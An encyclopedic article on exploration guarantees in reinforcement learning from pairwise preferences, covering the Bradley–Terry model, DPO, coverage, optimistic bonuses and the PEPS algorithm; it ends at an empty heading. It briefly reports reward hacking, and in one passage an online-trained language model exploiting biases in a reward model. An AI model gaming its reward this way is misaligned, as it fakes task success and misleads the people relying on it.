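# Provable exploration in reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences

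## Learning from comparisons and why the learner must explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, gets better at a task by attempting it. In the standard setting, the environment returns a number, called the reward, after every action, and the learner looks for behaviour that makes the total reward large. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner instead makes two attempts, and its only feedback is a judge's choice of the better one. Researchers have applied this method to robot teaching, game playing and clinical trials, and developers of language models use it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

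Learning from comparisons is useful because people can often see which of two attempts is better even when they cannot write a formula to score them. A badly written formula leads to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without doing the task. But a judge can only compare attempts the learner has made. If the learner never makes a good attempt, no number of comparisons will reveal one, so it needs a rule for exploration, that is, for deciding what to try next. Since about 2020, theorists have been proving how many attempts and how many comparisons particular rules need.

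### A task with a hidden reward

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a), and the reward r(τ) of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at its steps. The value V(π) of a policy is the average of r(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and the best policy, π⋆, has the highest value.

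*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps this setup, except that the learner never observes the reward, which still defines the best policy. The expert may compare single actions or whole trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) explains that comparing two actions can require the expert to predict their long-term consequences, while two trajectories are easier to judge because the expert can see the results. However, the learner then receives only one judgment for the entire sequence and has to work out which steps were responsible for it.

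To learn anything about the reward from such verdicts, one needs an assumption linking the two. Nearly all the proofs use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(r(τ₁)) / [exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))] = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two equally good trajectories split the votes evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the judge prefers the better trajectory about 73% of the time; a gap of 3 gives 95%.

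Some noise in the judgements can help rank policies correctly. Xu and colleagues give the example of a risky policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 otherwise, and a safe policy that always earns 0.01. The risky policy has ten times the value, yet a judge who never errs would prefer its trajectory only one time in ten. They also prove that, with error-free judgements, three policies can form a cycle in which each beats the next. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring a trajectory depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. In this example, the risky policy then wins about 52% of comparisons, which gives the correct ranking.

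*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) starts from a general preference function instead of assuming that a hidden reward determines the comparisons. The only requirement is that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to one.

Since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes no probability, and comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. With language models, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so one can even add a different amount for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Finding an optimal policy therefore remains a well-defined goal, but some familiar methods no longer work. Q-learning,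 for instance, estimates the total future reward from each state and action, and comparisons offer no unbiased estimate of that total.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves that, for problems with one decision per round, preferences under the Bradley–Terry model are statistically as efficient as observed rewards, even though each comparison gives the learner a single bit instead of a number. In longer tasks, much of the difficulty lies in generating the right trajectories for the judge to compare.

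### Two goals and two costs

Guarantees come in two forms. Regret adds up what the learner loses while learning:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds t = 1, …, T of [V(π⋆) − V(π_t)],

where π_t is the policy in use in round t. A learner stuck on a policy 0.1 below the best has regret 0.1·T, which grows for ever at the same pace. A bound proportional to √T means that the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T. The other kind of guarantee ignores losses along the way and concerns only the policy π̂ that the learner hands over at the end. That policy is ε-optimal if V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ ε, and a theorem will typically promise this with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret suits a system that serves users while it learns; ε-optimality suits training in a simulator, where bad attempts hurt nobody. The square root links them, since 1/√T falls to ε after about 1/ε² rounds. Halving the permitted error quadruples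 the work.

The learner's work is measured in two ways. The interaction cost is the number of environment steps, or of generated responses for a language model, and the comparison cost is the number of judgements. Xu and colleagues count them separately because comparisons come from human workers and often cost more than running the agent. Separate counts also show how a learner trades one for the other. Comparing two trajectories of 20 steps uses 40 steps and one judgement, but a learner may also run thousands of attempts without requesting any judgements, to find out where its actions lead.

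### Why random behaviour fails

In a task with 5 steps and 5 actions at each step, where exactly one sequence of actions earns the reward, an agent that acts at random plays that sequence with probability (1/5)⁵, or about once in 3,125 attempts. With 20 steps, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, which would take about three years at a million attempts per second. Comparisons don't help until one attempt succeeds, because both trajectories in every pair earn the same reward and either is equally likely to be preferred.

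Such tasks are called "combination locks", and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces them back at least to Koenig and Simmons. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a version with two actions per state, one leading along a chain and the other to a dead end, where random play needs on the order of 2^H attempts. But the lock is easy for a learner that keeps track of where it has been. Suppose that in the 20-step task every wrong action ends in a visible dead end. A learner that repeats the actions it knows to be good, and tries something new only at the first unfamiliar state, wastes at most four attempts per step, so it plays the winning sequence within 81 attempts.

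Random exploration is still inefficient when a little randomness is mixed into otherwise sensible behaviour. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), an agent descends through a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each, and a chest in the far corner holds either treasure or a bomb. To reach the chest, the agent must move right in every row, and each move right carries a tiny penalty. A learner that follows its current best guess observes the penalty but no evidence of treasure, so it stays away. One that perturbs its best guess at random still needs on the order of 2^N episodes, which is over a quadrillion (10¹⁵) at N = 50. A learner that moves right whenever it knows how needs at most 50. The lock in *PC-PG* (2020) is harder, with small penalties all along the correct path. The method tested there builds a policy cover, a set of policies that together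 reach every part of the environment that can be reached with appreciable probability.

### The language-model version

A language model fits the same framework. The prompt x is the first state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the finished response y is the trajectory. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so nothing in the environment is random after the prompt. Many analyses, including *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), instead treat the whole response as a single action.

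Training starts from a reference model π_ref, which already writes fluently, and the objective includes a charge for leaving it:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's own responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

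where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal model is the reference model reweighted by reward, and a small β makes the reweighting violent. Suppose the reference model produces the best response to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and all others have a reward lower by 1. With β = 1 the optimal policy produces it fewer than three times in 10,000. With β = 0.1 the odds go up by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives that response 69% of the time. So the policy worth finding can consist largely of something that the starting model almost never writes.

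Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone, and a comparison depends only on a difference between two responses to one prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

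−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimising it trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

The original DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made it online. At each training step, two responses were sampled from the current model, a larger language model chose between them, and the current model was updated on the result. A larger model provided the labels because human labels at that pace would be too expensive. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8%, with ties for the rest. The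 offline model had learned from human preferences, so the two models differed in the source of their labels as well as in when the labels were collected.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online DPO with the same reward model as judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with a length-corrected win rate of 27.3% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and reached 53.2% with offline DPO and 83.1% with online DPO. Refreshing the generating model only every ten updates still gave 81.6%. They sampled from the model's own probabilities and added nothing to encourage novelty. Fresh data does not always help, however. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved on its baseline while online DPO hardly moved, which the paper attributes to the online model exploiting biases in an external reward model.

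### Coverage, passive exploration and optimism

Theorists use coverage to explain why fresh data should matter. Coverage measures how well the collected data represent what a good policy would do. In Song and colleagues' definition, the reference model covers a policy π with constant C if the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds C. In the example with β = 0.1, the ratio for the best response is about 6,900. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs such a bound over all policies, whereas RLHF with a separate reward model needs it only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. In their analysis, "online" means that the model generates new responses during training, while the comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed.

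Collecting new comparisons can enlarge coverage. According to *Ultra-DPO* (2026), the data from online DPO grow to include every response to which the current policy gives positive probability. This holds in the limit of many samples, and a response with probability 1 in 10,000 is unlikely to appear until thousands of responses have been sampled. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, point out that a model that always gives the same answer adds no coverage, however often it is sampled.

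Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this reliance on the current policy's randomness passive exploration. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, they prove that it can fail even with only two possible responses. For any small enough β, there is a reference model with which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective throughout the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. As in the worked example, the reference model hardly ever produces the better response, so the judge has almost no chance to prefer it. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how often real reference models resemble it.

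Optimism is the classical alternative. For each option, the learner keeps the range of rewards consistent with the data and acts as though the top of the range were true. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the need for optimism with an example in which the learner observes rewards. One option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average has a 1 in 4 chance of permanently abandoning the better option. An optimistic learner tries it again because a single trial leaves the range wide.

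If the ranges contain the true rewards, the top of the chosen range is at least as high as the best option's true reward, so the loss in any round is at most the width of that range. The learner can therefore lose a lot only by choosing an option with a wide range, and choosing that option narrows the range. Widths shrink as one over the square root of the number of trials, and count-based bonuses come from this rate. Summing the widths over T rounds and A options gives regret of order √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with A^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for a greedy learner with uniformly random trials mixed in. In the grid with the chest, an optimistic learner assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside.

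## How comparisons narrow down an unknown linear reward

An optimistic learner needs a range of plausible rewards for every option. If each option has a separate range, the learner has to try them all, and a language model has far more possible responses than anyone could sample. Theorists therefore usually assume that the options have features in common. A feature vector φ(x, y) of d numbers describes each prompt and response, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

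r(x, y) = θ⋆ᵀφ(x, y).

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights θ⋆, so any comparison that improves its estimate of the weights also improves its reward estimates for responses it has never generated. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that φ can come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. In the models of Bai and colleagues, this gives 4,096 features. Developers often keep training these features along with the reward, but Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis.

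### Estimating the weights

For the i-th comparison, let z_i be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, weights θ give the observed judgement a probability of σ(θᵀz_i). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes all n judgements together most probable:

θ̂ = the θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B that minimises −Σ log σ(θᵀz_i).

This is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. The loss is convex, so standard software finds its minimum.

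The weights enter the loss only through the products θᵀz_i, so a comparison gives information only about how the two responses' features differ. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so a million comparisons between them would give a precise estimate of the second weight but leave the first unknown. The learner would know which response is better and by how much, but not the reward of either.

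The feature covariance matrix records which differences the data contain:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ.

For any direction u, the number uᵀΣ_D u is the average of (uᵀz_i)². It is large if the compared responses often differed along u and zero if they never did. In the example, Σ_D has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere.

If every item has its own feature, Σ_D is a graph Laplacian, with items as nodes and comparisons as links. The reward differences between all items are then identifiable only if the links connect every item to every other, directly or through other items. For example, if A is compared only with B, and C only with D, we can't tell whether A is better than C. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which in this case fixes the arbitrary overall level of reward.

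### How large the error can be

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, which Bai and colleagues quote for features of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ_D + λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The notation ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv), so the left side weights an error in each direction by how much data the learner has there. The bound is therefore tighter in directions with more data. On the right, d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B the largest length allowed for θ⋆, and C a constant that does not depend on the problem. Adding λI, where λ is a small number and I is the identity matrix, makes the matrix invertible even if some direction has no data. Since θ̂ and θ⋆ are at most 2B apart, this addition contributes at most 4λB² to the squared error, which explains the last term.

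The remaining symbol is the curvature constant,

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B. The slope is smallest at the largest difference allowed, and it falls roughly exponentially as B grows. But if single features have length up to 1, the rewards of two responses can differ by 2B, and the smallest slope is then 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). Zhu and colleagues use the first form in their lemma for pairs and the second in a theorem about rankings of several responses. The second is the safe choice under these assumptions.

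The bound follows from the gradient and curvature of the loss near the true weights θ⋆. The gradient at θ⋆ is pure noise, because it averages the gaps between each judgement and its probability, each multiplied by z_i. Measured relative to Σ_D, this noise has size about √(d/n). The second derivative of the loss is at least γΣ_D. The distance from θ⋆ to the minimum is at most the noise divided by the curvature, or about √(d/n)/γ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same error.

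The lemma takes the compared pairs as given, but an exploring learner picks its next pair based on earlier answers. This can bias the estimate, since the learner may drop a good response after a few unlucky comparisons. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) solved this problem for observed rewards with a bound that holds in all rounds at once, however the learner picks its data. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) uses a bound of the same kind for comparisons. This bound replaces d with roughly d·log t after t rounds, which is a small increase.

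### From the error bound to a bonus

When data arrive one comparison at a time, a sum is more convenient than an average. Let V = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ. Multiplying the squared bound by n, and absorbing that n into λ, gives

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V ≤ ξ, where ξ = C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ).

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, long in the directions with few comparisons and short in those with many. This is the confidence set. To act optimistically, the learner values a feature difference u at the highest reward that any weights in the set would give it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

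uᵀ(θ − θ̂) ≤ ‖u‖_{V⁻¹} · ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ ξ‖u‖_{V⁻¹},

and some point on the edge of the ellipsoid attains this limit. If one ignores the separate cap on the length of θ, the optimistic value is therefore exactly

uᵀθ̂ + ξ‖u‖_{V⁻¹}.

The second term is the elliptical bonus. The learner can calculate it before asking the judge anything, because it depends on the compared features, not on the answers.

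Suppose a response has two features, level of detail and formality. The learner has made 399 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in detail alone, and 3 between responses that differ by 1 in formality alone. With λ = 1, V has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the full bonus, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1 give γ ≈ 0.197 and ξ ≈ 11.4.

| Difference being valued | Comparisons along it | ‖u‖_{V⁻¹} | Bonus |
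|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of detail | 399 | 1/√400 = 0.05 | 0.57 |
| One unit of formality | 3 | 1/√4 = 0.50 | 5.7 |
| One unit of both | none directly | 0.502 | 5.7 |

A hundredfold difference in data produces a tenfold difference in the bonus. The last row shows that a combination is about as uncertain as its least-known part. The absolute numbers are less useful because, with B = 1, no two rewards can differ by more than 2, so a bonus of 5.7 rules nothing out. In their practical algorithm, Bai and colleagues replace ξ with a coefficient tuned by experiment.

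Suppose the bonus has a coefficient of 1 and the estimated weights are 0.5 for detail and 0.3 for formality. Relative to a default response, adding the bonus gives one more unit of detail an optimistic value of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and one more unit of formality 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The learner therefore tries the more formal response, even though its estimated value is lower. If the estimates stay the same, detail comes out ahead after 13 more comparisons along formality.

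When the learner cannot collect new data, Zhu and colleagues use the same ellipsoid but subtract the bonus, so that the policy avoids responses whose value is uncertain. They construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the highest estimated reward leaves an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset holds. With n comparisons, the loss of their pessimistic policy shrinks as 1/√n. Pessimism matters here because a fixed dataset may never correct an overestimate, while an online learner collects evidence against it by trying the overestimated option.

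### The elliptical potential lemma

Each comparison shrinks the bonus along its own direction. A regret bound needs more than that, because the learner could in principle keep finding new directions in which it is uncertain. The elliptical potential lemma limits how long this can go on. Let V₀ = λI, let z_t be the feature difference compared in round t, with length at most L, and let V_t = V_{t−1} + z_t z_tᵀ. Write w_t = ‖z_t‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} for the width, which is the bonus without the factor ξ, just before the comparison. Then

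Σ min(1, w_t²) ≤ 2 log(det V_T / det V₀) ≤ 2d · log(1 + TL²/(dλ)).

The proof tracks the determinant of V, which grows as the ellipsoid loses volume. Adding z_t z_tᵀ multiplies the determinant by 1 + w_t², so a comparison with width 1 doubles it, and one with width 0.1 raises it by 1%. After T rounds, the logarithm of the determinant has grown by Σ log(1 + w_t²). The first inequality follows because min(1, w_t²) is at most 2 log(1 + w_t²). For the second, the d eigenvalues of V_T sum to at most dλ + TL². The determinant is their product, which is largest when they are all equal, so it is at most (λ + TL²/d)^d.

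With two features, λ = 1 and differences of length at most 1, the squared widths over 1,000 rounds sum to less than 25. The widths themselves therefore sum to at most about 158, compared with 1,000 if the width stayed at 1.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea to Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, call it a key part of analysing linear bandits, problems with one decision per round and a linear reward. The short proof above also appears in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025). A starting matrix with λ close to zero makes the bound on the right large. Saha and Gopalan avoid this by first comparing random pairs until every direction has some data. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the lemma to starting matrices that are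 nearly zero.

### Adding up the regret

Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm shows how these pieces produce a regret bound. In each round, the learner receives a set of items and has to choose two for comparison. Its regret is the average shortfall of the two from the best item in the set. It keeps as candidates the items whose optimistic advantage over every other item is positive, and then compares the two candidates whose difference has the largest width. The proof has four steps:

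1. The true weights lie in the confidence set, so the best item's optimistic advantage over any other is at least its true advantage. It therefore stays among the candidates.
2. Any other candidate has a positive optimistic advantage over the best item. By the estimate, it therefore falls short by less than ξ times the width of the difference between them. The estimate is itself wrong by at most the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most 2ξ times that width.
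3. The learner chose the widest pair of candidates, and the best item was available for it. The width in step 2 is therefore at most w_t, and the regret of the round is at most 2ξw_t.
4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of w_t over T rounds is at most √(T · Σw_t²). The potential lemma limits this to about √(dT), up to a logarithmic factor.

Since ξ is of order √d/γ, the total is of order d√T/γ. One factor of √d comes from the size of the confidence set and the other from the number of directions the learner must explore. The average loss per round falls to ε after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, again ignoring logarithms.

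Saha and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT). Their proof generates Bradley–Terry comparisons by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the rewards and checking which of two noisy rewards is larger. Learning from comparisons is therefore at least as hard as learning from those noisy rewards. A second, more complicated algorithm nearly reaches the limit, with regret of order √(dT log K) for K items per round. It splits the data into stages within which the judgements are independent, which permits narrower ranges. The improvement disappears once K approaches 2^d.

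A learner judged only on its final policy can ignore regret and always compare the pair with the largest width, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) applies this measure of uncertainty to neural networks and proves that the final policy's error shrinks as √(d̃/T), where d̃ replaces the number of features.

Bai and colleagues state a bound of order d√T/γ for a language model that maximises optimistic reward, but their proof has a gap. It sums the widths of single responses, while the matrix stores differences between responses, and the potential lemma applies only if the sum and the matrix use the same vectors. For example, suppose two responses have features (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0), and λ = 4, as in their theorem. Comparing them adds nothing to the matrix along the first feature, so each response's width stays at least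 0.35 and the sum grows in proportion to T instead of √T. The proof also uses an error bound for fixed pairs, although the learner picks its pairs adaptively. Both problems look repairable by measuring each response relative to a fixed reference response, comparing it with that same reference, and using an error bound valid in all rounds.

Another difficulty is computing the optimistic choice, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say is NP-hard in general for linear bandits. They reduce the computation by updating the choice only when the determinant has doubled, which raises the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √2. In the example with two features and 1,000 rounds, the determinant can double at most 17 times. Even one update would still be infeasible if it had to search all possible responses of a language model.

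### When the judge sees only whole trajectories

In a task with several steps, rewards add up along a trajectory, and so do features:

φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_H, a_H).

The estimate, the matrix and the bonus keep the same form, with z_i now the difference between two such sums. But many sets of step rewards give the same total. Suppose an agent can pick up a key and open a door, each with its own feature, and in each of 100 comparisons one trajectory includes both actions and the other neither, so every z_i is (1, 1). With λ = 1, the width for doing both falls from 1.41 to 0.10, while the width for picking up the key alone falls from 1 to 0.71. The width for the difference between the two actions stays at 1.41, because the comparisons don't determine whether the judge rewards the key, the door or both equally.

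Trajectories that separate the two actions solve the problem quickly. After ten more comparisons in which one agent picks up the key and the other does nothing, the width for the key falls to 0.29. The width for the door also falls, to 0.30, even though no trajectory ever opened the door alone, because the learner can subtract the key's reward from the known total. In a real environment, the learner may first have to find a policy that produces such trajectories.

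*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) drops the assumption that trajectory features are sums. The judge can then reward properties of the whole trajectory, and the best action can depend on the whole history so far. The learner knows how the environment responds to its actions. With S states and H steps, its regret is of order S·H·d·√T, up to logarithms.

If the features are sums and the learner explores by single state-action pairs but receives feedback on whole trajectories, the matrix that guides exploration contains features of single steps, while the reward error depends on differences between sums. The potential lemma therefore does not connect the two directly. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the error in terms of whole trajectories before applying the lemma.

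## Small environments: steering to each state and comparing actions there

If a judge sees only whole trajectories, the learner has to produce pairs of trajectories that show the effect of a single action. In an environment with few states, it can steer to one state, try two actions there and ask the judge to compare the results. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2020, does this without ever estimating the reward. It came with the first finite-time guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, a bound on the steps and comparisons it needs to find an ε-optimal policy.

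Below, S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. Xu and colleagues scale the rewards so that the best achievable value lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that each state can occur at only one step. A state that can occur at several steps counts as a separate state at each one, which can multiply S by up to H.

### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose first that the learner has a simulator it can start from any state. It begins with the last step, where nothing follows the action, and compares actions to find the best one in each state. Then it moves back one step. To compare actions a and a′ in state s, it takes a and follows the policy already found for the later steps, then returns to s and does the same with a′. The judge picks the better trajectory. Both trajectories follow the same policy after the first action, so any systematic difference between them comes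 from that action.

A duelling-bandit algorithm, which looks for the best of K options using noisy pairwise comparisons, decides which actions to compare and when to stop. One such algorithm, OPT-Maximize, needs about K/ε² comparisons to find an option that wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against every other option. It assumes strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c.

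Losses from poor choices add up over the H steps, so each loss can be at most ε/H. Keeping losses that small takes about H²A/ε² comparisons per state and H²SA/ε² in total. Each comparison uses up to 2H simulator steps, so the total is about H³SA/ε² steps. These bounds, like the others in this section, leave out constants and logarithms.

### When policies beat each other in a cycle

This procedure works only if the better policy also wins more comparisons. With an error-free judge, it may not. Xu and colleagues' example of a cycle uses a task in which the first action settles the outcome:

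| Policy | Reward of a trajectory | Value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | 36% |
| Sure thing | always 0.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Good odds | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 54% |

The sure thing beats the long shot in 80% of comparisons, good odds beats the sure thing in 60%, and the long shot beats good odds in 52%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Gilbert and colleagues with discovering such cycles in 2015. In work on language models, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a cycle of three policies over nine ranked outcomes. The policies have the same average rank, yet each beats the next with probability 5/9.

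Xu and colleagues rule out cycles by assumption. Whenever policy π has a higher value than π′ from state s, they require

P(π beats π′ from s) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ · [V_s(π) − V_s(π′)]

for some constant C₀ > 0. This holds if the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, because averaging over trajectories then preserves the ranking. It also holds for an error-free judge if each policy always produces the same trajectory.

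When outcomes are random, the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee that the policy with the higher value wins most comparisons. For example, a policy that earns 10 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 otherwise has a value of 1, but it wins only 44% of comparisons against a policy that always earns 0.5. If all trajectory rewards lie between 0 and 1, the logistic function is nearly linear over the range of reward differences, so comparisons can misrank only policies of similar value. Xu and colleagues list Bradley–Terry among the models that satisfy their assumption, but they mean a version applied directly to policy values.

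Another remedy is to show the judge more trajectories at once. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) have the judge compare the average quality of two batches. In the earlier example of a one-in-ten chance of 1 against a sure 0.01, an error-free judge prefers the risky policy 10% of the time when comparing single trajectories, 52% with batches of 7, and 88% with batches of 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best action wins most contests once the batch size reaches the order of D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible reward and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. In their simulation with D = 10, batches of 2 or 4 led to the wrong policy and larger ones to the right policy. However, the judge has to review two whole batches for each comparison.

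A third option is to redefine the best policy. The von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly a random mixture of policies, that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the table, it plays good odds 71% of the time, the long shot 24% and the sure thing 5%, for a value of 0.265. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows how to find this winner by solving a two-player game. When there is a hidden reward and transitions are deterministic, the winner coincides with the optimal policy.

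The Borda winner is the option that wins most often against a randomly chosen opponent. It always exists, but in the table it is the sure thing, which has the lowest value. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies a learner that compares two of K options at every state it visits. The pair it shows can affect the next state, and preferences may change between episodes. If the transitions are known, the best possible regret in Borda scores over T episodes is of order (H³SK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The average loss per episode then shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes, rather than the four times needed when regret grows as √T.

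### Steering without a simulator

In most environments, the learner cannot simply start in the state it wants to examine. PEPS solves this with an artificial reward. It works backwards from the last step and does the following for each state s:

1. It sets a reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for everything else.
2. It runs EULER, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, on this reward for N₀ episodes.
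3. Whenever the agent arrives at s, it takes an action chosen by the duelling-bandit algorithm and then follows the policy already fixed for later steps. After every second arrival, the judge compares the two trajectories.
4. When the episodes run out or the duel ends, PEPS fixes the winning action in s.

The learner can see the artificial reward, so it can again use methods that need numerical rewards. The judge's hidden reward matters only after the agent has reached s.

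Some states are hard to reach under any policy. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s. The proof ignores states with μ(s) below ε/(2S). There are at most S of them, so even the worst actions there reduce the policy's value by at most ε/2 in total. For every other state, the regret bound guarantees that EULER reaches it at least half as often as the best steering policy would.

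Xu and colleagues analyse two versions. In the first, every duel has the same target accuracy, ε/H. A duel needs about H²A/ε² arrivals at its state, and a state that the agent reaches with probability ε/(2S) requires 2S/ε times as many episodes. With S states and H steps per episode, the total is about H³S²A/ε³ steps.

The second version lets each duel run until the episodes run out. It uses Beat-the-Mean, which needs no accuracy target but also assumes that the edge of a over c is at most the edge of a over b plus that of b over c. The error at state s ends up near ε/√(μ(s)SH), so it is larger for states that are harder to reach. Those states are also visited less often, so the errors still sum to at most order ε when weighted by how often the best policy visits each state. This version needs H²S²A/ε² steps and HS²A/ε² comparisons.

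### What the guarantee costs

Both versions also need S⁴AH³/ε steps for EULER to learn how to reach the states. The table gives the bounds for 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1. The lower bounds from ordinary reinforcement learning, which no method can beat in the worst case, also apply here.

| | Comparisons | Steps, leading term | Steps, learning to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | SA/ε² = 8,000 | HSA/ε² = 40,000 | – |
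| PEPS, same accuracy everywhere | H²SA/ε² = 200,000 | H³S²A/ε³ = 200 million | 800 million |
| PEPS, accuracy depends on reachability | HS²A/ε² = 800,000 | H²S²A/ε² = 4 million | 800 million |

Xu and colleagues compare the leading terms, and by that measure the second version takes 98% fewer steps. When the steps needed for steering are included, the totals are 1,000 million for the first version and 804 million for the second, so the second takes about a fifth fewer steps but needs four times as many comparisons. The leading term exceeds the steering term only when ε is below 1/S (here 0.05) in the first version and below 1/(S²H) (here 0.0005) in the second.

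The comparison bound is more encouraging. For the first version, it is within a factor of H² of the lower limit. Up to constants, this version needs no more comparisons than the learner with a simulator, although PEPS takes extra steps to find its own way to each state.

Zhang and colleagues' method also works backwards, but it ends each stage as soon as the best actions are clear. Its bound grows in proportion to S instead of S², and it returns the exact optimal policy. However, the bound also grows as the inverse square of the probability of reaching the least accessible state. PEPS can ignore such a state because it aims only for an ε-optimal policy.

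### Building the policy cover first

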